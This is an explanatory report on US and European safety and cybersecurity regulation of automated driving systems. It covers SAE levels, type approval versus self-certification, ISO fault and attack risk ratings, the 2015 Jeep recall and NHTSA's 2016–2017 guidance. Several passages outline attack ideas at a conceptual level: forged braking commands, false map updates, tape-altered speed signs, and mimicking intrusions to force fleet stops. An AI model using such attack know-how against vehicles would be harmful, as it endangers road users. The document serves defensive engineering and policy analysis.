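# US and European safety and cybersecurity frameworks for automated driving systems

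## Automated driving, its regulators and three kinds of risk

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the entire driving task, with no human watching the road while the system is engaged. The most familiar vehicles with an ADS are driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

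Passengers and pedestrians cannot tell by looking whether an automated car is safe or whether somebody could hack it, so the company that built it has to provide evidence. Since 2015, authorities in the United States and Europe have been working out what that evidence should be and who gets to see it. Some of what they have issued is law, but much of it is guidance, research planning or proposals, which companies may ignore without penalty. The binding and non-binding documents are easy to confuse because they use much the same vocabulary.

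### What an automated driving system does

US and European regulators take many of their terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). The standard defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or route. SAE sorts systems into six levels according to how the driver and the system divide these responsibilities.

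| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot go on | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
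| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, everyone on board is a passenger. A car that can pull over by itself only where the road has a clear shoulder is still Level 3, because it cannot always do so.

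SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". The manufacturer assigns the level based on the roles it intends the system and the person to play, and nobody can determine the level by watching the car. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance, also leaves this decision to the company. A regulator who learns that a taxi is Level 4 therefore knows what its manufacturer intends it to do, but not how well it does it.

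The operational design domain (ODD) is more informative. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), an attachment to a filing in California, covers every type of road that a taxi can reach, from freeways to parking lots, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway, and a map shows the outer boundary. Within that boundary, Waymo may further restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours or near certain road features. A company that calls its taxi safe throughout such a domain needs evidence that covers foggy freeways at night as well as sunny side streets.

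If snow starts during a trip and the car cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. Waymo states that its ADS can do this whenever it meets conditions outside its operating limits. SAE gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre that has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. The car may also stop in its current lane, which is why the word is "minimal" and why the U.S. Department of Transportation added that a stop outside an active lane was preferable. The term's meaning has changed slightly since the 2017 guidance, under which a Level 3 car could reach a minimal risk condition by handing control to a person. Under the 2021 standard, such a handover does not count, and the vehicle must have stopped.

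If the car halts before an object in its lane, a remote assistant may look through the car's cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to continue. Under SAE's definitions, the ADS is still driving, because the assistant only gives advice and does not control the steering or brakes.

### Who issues the documents, and with what power

In the United States, the federal authority is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind every manufacturer. It can also investigate defects and require recalls, and these powers extend to automated driving. NHTSA also issues nonbinding guidance. The department said the 2017 guidance had "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". The states regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles. Because there is no federal standard for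 how well an automated driving system must drive, companies face a patchwork of state laws, as NHTSA described it in its 2026 entry in the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), in Geneva, sets the international rules. It is a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the United States, China, Japan and South Korea also take part. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes it as the place where governments coordinate their vehicle rules. NHTSA leads the US delegation. The forum adopted the UN rules for automated driving in June 2026. It works under two treaties, and a rule's legal force depends on which treaty it belongs to.

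The 1958 Agreement lets countries adopt UN Regulations and approve vehicles against them. Under the current text (United Nations, 2016), once one country's authority has approved a type of vehicle or part, every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". A regulation passes unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, but it binds only the countries that choose to apply it.

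The second treaty is the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), in force since August 2000. Governments created it so that the forum could also serve countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs's *UN Vehicle Regulations*. Countries can use the global technical regulations made under the treaty whether or not they approve vehicles before sale. These regulations do not change national law by themselves. Each government decides through its own procedure whether and how to adopt them, and it may keep stricter rules.

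The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but this does not seem to bar the country from the older 1958 Agreement. Article 1 of that agreement names self-certification as an alternative procedure, and *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), from the international manufacturers' association OICA, concluded that countries which use it may join. *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, from the German car industry's association VDA, holds instead that self-certification means the United States is "fundamentally barred". Mutual recognition seems the more likely obstacle, because the United States would have to admit vehicles based on a foreign authority's approval for any UN Regulation it applied.

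The European Union is a party to both treaties, and its vehicle approval law incorporates the UN Regulations, according to *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026). The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes vehicle legislation and writes detailed technical rules under it. The Commission also proposes how the Union should vote in Geneva, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, decides.

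National authorities grant type approvals. Germany's is the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and the United Kingdom's is the Vehicle Certification Agency, which describes its role in *UNECE Type Approval*. The UK has left the EU but remains in the 1958 Agreement, so other countries that apply a UN Regulation still accept the agency's approvals under it. Germany and the UK have also passed their own laws on driverless vehicles.

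The European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC) also publishes documents that look official but have no legal force. It brings together companies, researchers and public authorities, and the European Commission recognises and supports it. Gräter, Rosenquist and colleagues (2024) present the *ERTRAC Roadmap on CCAM* as the position of an independent platform. The roadmap sets out a long-term vision for connected and automated driving and the next steps towards it. ERTRAC's documents are useful as a record of what European industry and researchers thought they did not yet know how to do.

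### What a regulator can demand before sale

In the United States, a company that builds a new driverless taxi certifies the vehicle itself. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a motor vehicle unless it complies with the applicable safety standards and is covered by a certification. Under *49 USC 30115*, the manufacturer or distributor issues the certification and fixes a permanent label to the vehicle. It may not issue the certification if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

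NHTSA does not grant permission at this stage and does not have to see any test reports. The standards contain test procedures, but these govern the agency's own compliance checks. NHTSA has restated in a notice that manufacturers do not have to design vehicles so that the agency can run these procedures. The agency's strength is that it can later test a vehicle, open an investigation or require a recall.

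Such a system only works if the standards are precise enough for a company to know whether it has met them, so federal law requires them to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out. A stopping distance easily meets that requirement, but "drives safely in a city" is too vague. Since none of the standards covers overall driving performance, the label on a driverless taxi covers things like its brakes, lamps and seat belts, but not how well the computer drives.

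In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits the type to the authority, which checks it against the regulation, often through an appointed testing body called a technical service. The authority must also check that the factory will keep producing vehicles that match the approved type, and it must refuse approval if the conditions are not met. If vehicles on the road are later found to breach the technical requirements, the country that approved them has three months, extendable once by up to three more, to get the fault corrected. It must withdraw the approval if the fault remains. Other countries may stop sales in the meantime.

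A European authority can therefore demand documents and tests from a company that has not yet sold anything, while NHTSA ordinarily cannot. However, an approval authority checks vehicles against written regulations, so it had little to check driverless vehicles against before a regulation for them existed. Some US states also require permission that the federal government does not. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, had approved the design domain in Waymo's filing in November 2025, under the state's power over the operation of vehicles. A car that crosses a state border is subject to different rules.

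### Three reasons to run a stop sign

If a driverless taxi runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist, the cause could be any of three different things. Engineers have a separate discipline and standard for each.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed front camera. ISO 26262 sets out a process for finding such malfunctions, rating the harm they could cause and designing the vehicle to prevent it.

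An automated vehicle's software may fail to recognise a road sign partly covered by a branch, even though the camera works perfectly. The system works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call the field that deals with such insufficiencies the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard ISO 21448 sets out how to look for them, reduce them and test for those still unknown.

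Cybersecurity means protecting a vehicle and its connected services from deliberate attack. For example, an attacker might send the car a falsified map update that omits the stop sign at a junction. ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing this risk from the first concept of a vehicle to the end of its life.

A remedy for one of these risks may be useless against the others. A second camera of the same kind can let the car cope with the loss of the first, but it won't stop the same software from misreading a half-hidden sign, and it won't correct a false map. The evidence available for each risk also differs. Engineers can measure how often a component fails. They can also drive many miles and count how often unfamiliar signs appear, though they will seldom encounter the rare ones. Attacks don't occur at a comparable rate, because an attacker chooses when to act and may reach every car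 in a fleet at once if they all accept the same message.

The three kinds of risk also overlap. Someone who sticks tape on a sign so that the software misreads it attacks the car through a weakness in its intended function. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for harmful faults, and threat analysis is the same search for attacks. Each can miss a case like this if different teams carry them out and don't share their findings. Between 2015 and 2022, engineers proposed several ways of doing the two together.

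### Evidence that others can check

Assurance is the evidence and argument that give others grounds to believe a system is safe or secure enough. Waymo writes in its California filing that it completes "a thorough validation process" before it goes driverless in a new area. That may well be true, but it is an assertion. Assurance would require showing the results of the process to someone able to question them.

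Even then somebody must judge what is enough, because "unreasonable risk" comes with no number attached. The draft global technical regulation that Sidley described in March 2026 set no quantitative threshold for driving performance. It relied on several kinds of evidence together, and most of what a regulator can ask for is among them:

- A self-assessment is the company's own account of how it deals with safety, and its value depends on how much the company chooses to tell.
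- In an audit, outsiders or an independent team within the company examine how it finds and controls risks; a good result speaks for the organisation and only indirectly for the car.
- Simulation lets engineers run the software through huge numbers of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage, provided they can show that the simulated world behaves enough like the real one.
- On a test track the real vehicle meets staged hazards that testers can repeat exactly, though they can stage only so many.
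- Road testing exposes the vehicle to traffic nobody has scripted, at the price of long waits for the rare events that matter most.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as all of the above, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a regulator can attack it claim by claim.
- In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data from vehicles already on the road, so that the authority learns of failures that every earlier test missed, in some cases because someone has been hurt.

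## 2015 to 2022: analysing faults and attacks together

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the magazine *Wired* described how two software experts had taken over many functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. On 24 July, *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) reported that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, would recall about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, by one account under government pressure. The Jeep had no automated driving system, but its radio had a mobile data connection, and flaws in the radio's software let outsiders reach the systems that control the car.

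NHTSA had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file when it opened its inquiry into the recall. The opening form, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), has only one entry in its tally, listed under "Other", which is that experts had publicly shown they could control vehicle systems remotely. The agency still referred to a "software security defect condition".

FCA US was more careful with the word "defect". It first filed its recall notice on 23 July 2015. A later version, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), states that the company has not determined that a defect exists in the legal sense, but is recalling 1,416,903 vehicles anyway to protect its customers. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, begins by saying that FCA has decided there is a safety defect. Federal rules prescribe that sentence for recall letters, which probably explains the difference. In practice, the recall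 treated a security weakness as a safety defect, but it did not settle whether the law regards a weakness as a defect before anyone has used it to do harm.

The repair was also unusual. On 22 July the mobile network operator closed the radio's open port from its own end, which according to FCA US ended the long-range risk immediately. Short-range wireless access, from about 30 metres, was still possible. The permanent remedy was a software update, which the company sent to owners on USB drives. Figures in FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) show that the company had repaired about three-quarters of the vehicles by late April 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017. If the operator had been unable to close the port, some 350,000 cars would still have been open to long-range attack nine months after the demonstration.

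### Rating a fault

Companies have one established procedure for analysing faults and another for analysing attacks. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard on a motorway although the road ahead is clear. To analyse faults under ISO 26262, engineers first define the system, in this case the parts of the taxi that decide when to brake and apply the brakes. They list how it could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction would matter. Then they rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales.

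| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class | Braking taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries | S3 |
| Exposure | E0: incredible situation | E4: common situation, typically over 10% of operating time | E4 |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm | C3 |

A rough calculation shows why the taxi scores so badly. It assumes the taxi is travelling at 90 km/h, with a lorry 30 metres behind at the same speed. The taxi brakes at 8 m/s². The lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 5 m/s². About three seconds after the taxi began to brake, the lorry hits it with a speed difference of almost 60 km/h. People in the back seat may well die, so severity is S3.

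The British Standards Institution's code of practice PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), explains controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", so it depends on more than the driver of the faulty vehicle. Nobody in the driverless taxi can release the brakes, and the lorry driver behind cannot stop in time, so controllability is rated C3. Exposure is E4 if the taxi spends more than a tenth of its operating time on motorways with traffic close behind.

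The three classes determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Unless one of the classes is zero, engineers can find the level by adding them: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. The taxi scores 10, so preventing unintended braking becomes a safety goal at level D. The standard's usual hardware target at that level is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation.

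To achieve this, the engineers might require two independent channels to confirm an obstacle before the taxi brakes hard. This makes the taxi more likely to fail to brake for a real obstacle, so they also have to rate that hazard.

The integrity levels cover only malfunctions. If the software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a wall, engineers have to use ISO 21448, which has no such levels.

### Rating an attack

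ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, contains the corresponding procedure for attacks. Experts from 82 companies and 16 nations contributed to the standard, according to NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022).

Here engineers begin with an asset, something an attacker could damage or misuse. In the taxi, the asset is the braking command, which must come unaltered from the taxi's own driving computer. In the damage scenario, which describes the harm, the taxi brakes hard on a motorway and a lorry runs into it. The threat scenario describes how somebody could cause this, for example by breaking into the communication unit and forging a braking command.

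The engineers rate the impact of the damage scenario on road users from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finances, operation of the vehicle and privacy. For safety, they can use the severity classes of ISO 26262, where S3 corresponds to severe.

Next they trace the path an attacker would have to take and rate its feasibility from very low to high. One accepted method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity the attack requires. FCA US stated that exploiting the Jeep's flaws had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long period of writing code. An engineer who read the same about the taxi might well rate the feasibility as low.

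Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard lets each company decide how to combine them. A typical matrix gives 3 for a severe impact with low feasibility, 4 with medium and 5 with high.

The company then decides whether to avoid the risk by removing the function, reduce the risk, share it with others by contract or insurance, or retain it. For the taxi, it would presumably reduce the risk. BSI describes two suitable measures, a gateway that lets data travel in only one direction and a gateway that passes only messages on an approved list. Either would make it harder for an attacker to reach the brakes from the communication unit, and the engineers would rate the attack again with the gateway in place.

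However, "low" may be an underestimate. The Jeep researchers needed a car to practise on and a lot of time, but only once. Attacking another car with the same software would have taken them very little extra work.

### Why the ratings do not merge

The taxi's fault is rated D and the attack is rated 3. These ratings are hard to combine into one number because the two procedures share only one factor, severity.

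If the taxi had a lorry close behind it on a motorway for only half a percent of its operating time, its exposure class would fall from E4 to E2, the total to 8 and the integrity level to B. The lower level makes sense for a random fault, which would most likely occur in a less dangerous situation. But an attacker can wait for the lorry, so the taxi would need protection against attacks as if it were always in the worst situation it ever meets.

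The reliability of a brake valve changes slowly, and engineers can measure it. But if somebody publishes a tool that automates the attack on the taxi, the attack's feasibility may rise from low to high overnight, and the risk value from 3 to 5, although nothing in the taxi has changed. BSI therefore advises companies to update security estimates more often than estimates of purely accidental risks.

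The difference matters most for redundancy. If each of the two braking channels fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours, which meets the engineers' target. But if both channels run the same vulnerable software, one attack can defeat them together, and the failure rates can no longer be multiplied. BSI adds that every extra component gives attackers another target, so the gain from redundancy may shrink to almost nothing. The EU's cybersecurity agency is more hopeful and recommends extra hardware components that can take over self-driving tasks (ENISA, 2019). The two positions are compatible if the components differ enough that the same attack does not work on both.

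The severity scale also does not account for the number of vehicles affected. Its highest rating is S3, whether one taxi brakes or a thousand brake at the same moment. NHTSA addresses one form of this problem by recommending that a password or key extracted from one vehicle should not give access to any other.

BSI warns that an integrity level based on random failures may be too low once attacks are considered. But if the company raised the level of every part that an attacker might reach, it would mostly gain protection against accidents. For example, safety engineers often add a checksum to a message, a number calculated from its contents, so that the receiver can detect corruption caused by interference. An attacker who knows the formula can change the message and the checksum together, so adding more checksums would not help. The receiver needs a digital signature that depends on a secret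 key.

BSI itself suggests limiting which attackers a system should withstand, using five capability levels from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. At level 4, a well-organised criminal or terrorist group can spend several person-weeks on an attack and use all the publicly available tools. At level 5, a hostile state can spend several person-years, develop its own methods and cultivate insiders. A company might estimate the risk numerically up to a chosen level. Above that level, it would plan for recovery on the assumption that it cannot prevent the attack. This avoids estimates that nobody can make reliably, but the argument for the taxi's safety then depends on which attackers the company chose to exclude.

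The safety and security teams can share a list of hazards. According to BSI, attacks typically don't create new unsafe states, but they make known ones more likely and make plausible some that engineers had dismissed as not credible. The security team can add hazards the safety team has identified, such as unintended braking, directly to its damage scenarios. In return, it can point out combinations that hardly ever arise by chance, such as a car accelerating by itself just as its brakes fail.

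### When safety and security conflict

Even with a shared list, the teams may disagree on the remedy. BSI's simplest example is a door that stays locked when its access system fails, which keeps intruders out but traps people inside during a fire.

The safe stop is the driverless equivalent of the door. NHTSA recommends that a vehicle that detects an attack be able to move to a minimal risk condition, as appropriate for the risk. This is sensible for a single taxi, but an attacker who learns what triggers the taxi's attack detection can make it stop by convincingly imitating an attack, without having to forge a braking command. If the same method works on every taxi in a city, the stopped taxis could block the streets, including for ambulances. Stopping abruptly on the motorway would also bring back the hazard that the engineers rated D.

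BSI asks for a proportionate response, which may be a request for maintenance, a fallback mode or a minimal risk state. It acknowledges that this is difficult, because software that detects intruders on a car's internal network has to alert the other devices without disabling a vehicle that could be travelling at speed. The choice of response therefore belongs in both the safety and cybersecurity analyses. Analysts have to weigh the danger of driving on with a possible intruder in the network against the danger of stopping, which may be what the intruder wants.

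Security patches cause a conflict that is largely about time. The security team wants to install them at once, partly because attackers study published updates to find the holes they close, which puts cars without the updates at greater risk. The safety team first wants to know whether the new code affects the brakes. BSI recommends that companies apply updates promptly, but assess their effect on safety before installing them in safety-relevant systems. If a company delays an update, it should assess the resulting risk and have a designated person approve the delay. BSI's most practical advice is therefore to keep enough staff available to revise the safety case, so that paperwork does not hold up a patch.

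Many cars use an internal network called CAN, whose messages carry only eight bytes of data, too few for a digital signature. Braking messages cannot wait while the sender bundles them into larger ones. BSI accepts unsigned messages only if the company can show that outsiders cannot reach the network. That condition matters because the Jeep's attackers reached its internal network from outside.

Some conflicts have neat solutions. Mechanics need a diagnostic function that switches off individual brakes, but an attacker could misuse it. NHTSA suggests limiting the function to low speeds and preventing it from disabling all the brakes at once.

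When a conflict between safety and security has no neat solution, both organisations put safety first. NHTSA wants the safety of occupants and other road users to be the primary consideration, and BSI insists that security must not weaken safety requirements. BSI also admits that this doesn't settle whose safety should come first. A car that calls the emergency services at the slightest sign of a crash protects its own passengers best, but an attacker could use thousands of such cars to flood the emergency line. If the operators then block suspicious callers, they may block a real call from someone who is injured.

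### Who is responsible for a defaced road sign?

When a road sign is damaged, it is often unclear, unlike in the cases so far, whether a fault or an attacker is responsible. This makes the boundaries between the standards awkward to apply.

If graffiti covers half of a stop sign and a taxi fails to detect it, nothing has malfunctioned. If the vandal wasn't trying to fool the taxi's camera, the case falls under SOTIF, as it would if a branch were blocking the sign.

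In February 2021, ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues. The report describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately misled Tesla cars by using a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The cars read the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. They were using driver assistance systems, so a person at the wheel could have intervened. According to the report, such attacks on driving software were known at the time only from theory, laboratories and controlled trials.

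ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. That standard, however, covers the electrical and electronic systems of vehicles, which do not include road signs, and someone who alters a sign with tape has not broken into anything. The safety and cybersecurity teams could therefore each leave the case to the other. NHTSA tries to prevent this by naming road sign modification among the sensor risks that manufacturers should consider. Dede and colleagues also include altered signs in their attack scenarios.

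Finally, somebody may steal the sign. The camera correctly detects no sign, and a human driver who didn't know the area would also drive on. A map that shows the junction might prevent the taxi from doing so. Otherwise, this is a problem for the people who maintain the road, and neither SOTIF nor cybersecurity standards apply to them.

Sorting the cases by motive does little to help engineers, because neither they nor the taxi's software can determine why there is tape on a sign. The remedies are also largely the same whatever the motive. Dede and colleagues recommend comparing the sign with a digital map and using several kinds of sensor, and both measures would also help against graffiti.

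Motive does matter for testing. Engineers can photograph thousands of dirty and damaged signs and measure how often the software misreads them, but this collection will probably not include the one pattern an attacker needs to fool it. Engineers can generate such patterns and train the software on them, though Dede and colleagues report that this protects against only a limited set of attacks and can reduce accuracy. A company could therefore make its taxi harder to fool but slightly worse at reading ordinary signs. It can notice this only if it measures both, which is a good argument for having the safety and cybersecurity teams work on defaced signs together.

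Remote attacks on a car's planning software deserve more of engineers' time than altered road signs. Dede and colleagues rate the impact of altered signs and road markings as medium to high, but the risk of a cascade as low, since only passing cars are affected and a crew can restore a sign within hours. They rate both impact and cascade risk as high for a remote intruder who manipulates the software that plans the car's movements and can cause emergency braking. Such an intruder could automate the attack and reach vulnerable vehicles in many countries.

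### What the authorities advised

Between 2016 and 2022, US and European authorities published advice on these problems. None of it was binding, unlike UN Regulation No. 155, which makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of approval. The documents recommend different degrees of cooperation between safety and security engineers.

NHTSA issued its first cybersecurity best practices in 2016, the year after the Jeep recall. They applied to all modern vehicles, whereas the Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance covered cybersecurity specifically for automated driving. According to BSI's 2018 summary, NHTSA wanted several layers of defence: prevention, detection, response and the sharing of lessons. The response was meant to keep the driver able to control the vehicle. By 2022 NHTSA was recommending a minimal risk condition, which can also apply when there is no driver.

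The 2022 edition has 45 general and 25 technical recommendations, according to NHTSA. It describes a single development process for making vehicles free of unreasonable safety risks, including those from cyber threats. Cybersecurity has its own risk assessment within that process and should have "an independent voice" in safety design. This amounts to close coordination, but NHTSA does not ask engineers to analyse faults and attacks together. A company could follow the advice with two teams that meet regularly.

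NHTSA also wants companies to produce substantial evidence. It recommends that testers from outside the development team try to break into the vehicle, and that companies record how they deal with each weakness and consider annual audits. But it does not ask to see the results, and says only that a public version of the audit reports would be informative. It encourages companies to report weaknesses to Auto-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing centre, but NHTSA is not a member and does not access the information shared there. Companies may share more freely without the regulator present, but NHTSA, which can order recalls, may then learn of a weakness later than the manufacturer's competitors do.

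The UK government published eight principles for connected and automated vehicles in August 2017. It wanted board members to be personally accountable for security, and secondary measures wherever an automated function depends on sensor data or outside information. Companies should also be able to give assurance of their security, such as independent validation or certification, which goes further than NHTSA's internal reviews. The government did not ask for a joint analysis of safety and security, but two of its recommendations connect them. A company's incident plans should cover malfunctions as well as attacks, and a vehicle should fail safely if somebody compromises a critical function.

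BSI's PAS 11281 addresses safety and security together. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure sponsored it, and specialists from the safety consultancy Adelard wrote it. Although "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", this one is a code of practice made up of recommendations. The risk assessment should consider interactions and conflicts between safety and security, and a single assurance case should show that the product is adequately safe with security threats taken into account. An outsider, or an employee who did not work on the product, should examine whether threats to its security pose unacceptable risks to safety. The company should review the assurance case every year, and more often if threats change quickly.

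This is the most demanding of the British and American documents, and the only one that would require someone to write down how the taxi's safe stop and its intrusion detection affect each other. BSI noted that safety and security had separate processes. It asked for at least one point at which the specialists exchange concerns and agree on measures, but did not propose merging the processes. In 2018 it described techniques for a combined hazard search as still under development. It set out its reasoning for integration, but offered no trial in which a joint analysis found more hazards than two separate ones.

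ENISA approached the subject from the security side. For its smart cars report, it interviewed automotive security experts, listed the parts of a connected car that need protection and matched them with threats and countermeasures. The report's motto was "security for safety", but its stated objectives did not include a hazard analysis. A safety engineer can learn from it what attackers might do, but still has to work out what happens on the road. ENISA's later advice, *How to Secure the Connected & Automated Mobility (CAM) Ecosystem*, again recommended coordination, encouraging security and mobility experts to exchange knowledge.

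The 2021 report with the Joint Research Centre comes closer to a joint analysis, at least for the driving software. Dede and colleagues want companies to validate AI models and data throughout their life, against both unexpected situations and malicious manipulation, and want automotive, machine learning and cybersecurity experts to design the systems together. A team working this way would test the branch in front of the sign and the tape on the sign in the same programme. The report covers failed components in much less detail, so its proposal would bring SOTIF and cybersecurity together but leave functional safety largely unchanged.

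Britain has since revised its code. BSI published *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) on 7 April, and says the aim was to update the code and align it with other British standards for self-driving vehicles. In an undated statement of the code's scope that names no edition, BSI roughly divides the work between security management, which identifies the threat, the vulnerability and a possible remedy, and safety management, which assesses the consequences and manages the risk. BSI adds that the division is not fixed, because safety engineers may discover vulnerabilities and security engineers may discover hazards. It also counts a camera that reads road signs as digital communication between the vehicle and the outside world, so the tape on the speed limit sign falls within the stated scope.

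## 2016 and 2017: the first US guidance and voluntary self-assessment

The cybersecurity advice that NHTSA issued after the Jeep recall applied to all modern cars. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016, dealt mainly with self-driving cars. The agency chose guidance because a regulation would have taken longer. Much of the text reads like a draft regulation, and although companies were free to ignore it, NHTSA was already considering which parts to make binding.

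### The letter NHTSA wanted in 2016

The policy centred on a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas, from crashworthiness and cybersecurity to ethics. For each area, the company would indicate that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply, and an authorised company official would sign and date the answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company started testing a new automated feature on public roads. It also wanted a new letter after any significant update, such as software that let the car drive on faster roads.

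The letter would have been short, and NHTSA did not promise to verify it, though it might ask for more detail. But an official who had to sign the line "meets this guidance" under cybersecurity would have a good reason to find out whether it was true. NHTSA described the aim of the signatures as transparency, awareness and oversight within the company.

NHTSA's next steps included a rule making the letter compulsory. The agency was also considering a rule requiring anyone testing or operating automated vehicles to register with it. It discussed, without endorsing, government approval of automated vehicles before sale. In one version, manufacturers would continue to certify brakes and seat belts themselves, while NHTSA or an expert under its supervision would approve automated features that no federal standard covered, a process similar to European type approval.

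Congress would have had to change the law to require approval before sale, and NHTSA also saw a practical difficulty. It had no objective measure of how well a car drives, so its staff would at first have had to rely on engineering judgment, and manufacturers could not easily have predicted the result. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft before sale, pointed out that it deals with only a few manufacturers and seldom has to approve an entirely new airliner. Carmakers, by contrast, bring out models on a yearly cycle.

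### What the department dropped in 2017

In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation, under a new Secretary, replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*. The new document dropped the discussion of approval before sale and the plan to make the letter compulsory. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, had asked for many of the changes and was pleased. According to CEI's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the text shrank from 112 pages to 27, and the department now called its guidance "voluntary" 53 times. In 2016 the department had never called the guidance voluntary, although it had said that the guidance was not mandatory.

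The department reduced the 15 areas to 12 elements by dropping privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It gave no reasons in the guidance, but noted at the back that companies should also consider privacy and ethics. CEI offered its own reasons, arguing that privacy is a matter for the Federal Trade Commission, that registration is a matter for the states, and that nobody agrees on the right ethical framework for an automated car.

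The argument that NHTSA's 2016 registration request intruded on the states is weak. NHTSA asked companies to tell it what automated equipment they made, and to explain the system's abilities and limits inside the car, for example on a label. This was unlike the registration that gives a car its number plate, and federal rules already required carmakers to identify themselves and their products to NHTSA.

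The 2017 guidance kept only part of the 2016 discussion of ethics. In 2016 NHTSA had described a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it could pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car cannot make progress, obey the law and avoid all risk from oncoming traffic at the same time. NHTSA wanted companies to settle such conflicts openly, with advice from regulators, passengers and other road users. The 2017 guidance includes a similar case under traffic law, as something the car should handle safely, but the department no longer asked for open discussion. It also left out the harder case, in which the car can protect one person only by endangering another.

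The 2017 guidance also made some less obvious changes. In 2016 NHTSA wrote that tests "should include" a combination of simulation, test track and road, and in 2017 the department wrote that they "may include" one. The 2016 policy listed 28 driving skills, from merging at high speed to obeying a construction worker with a stop sign, and NHTSA wanted detailed reasons for any skill that a company considered inapplicable. The 2017 guidance only refers to the University of California research behind the list, which had described such skills as "necessary, but by no means sufficient". NHTSA had also wanted companies to record near misses, in which the car recognised a danger and avoided it. The 2017 guidance dropped that request, and its section on data concentrates on crashes.

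### The 12 elements

The table below gives the main point of each element and the number of hours NHTSA estimates a company needs to write it up for the public. The estimates come from the agency's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

| Element | What the company should address | Hours to write up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | A design process that finds hazards and deals with malfunctions | 30 |
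| 2. Operational design domain | Where and when the system can drive | 25 |
| 3. Object and event detection and response | Noticing and reacting to traffic, people, animals and roadworks | 45 |
| 4. Fallback | Reaching a minimal risk condition | 90 |
| 5. Validation methods | Tests of normal driving, crash avoidance and fallback | 90 |
| 6. Human machine interface | Telling people in and around the car what the system is doing | 25 |
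| 7. Vehicle cybersecurity | Risks to safety from attacks | 25 |
| 8. Crashworthiness | Protecting people when a crash happens | 25 |
| 9. Post-crash behaviour | Returning the system to a safe state after a crash | 25 |
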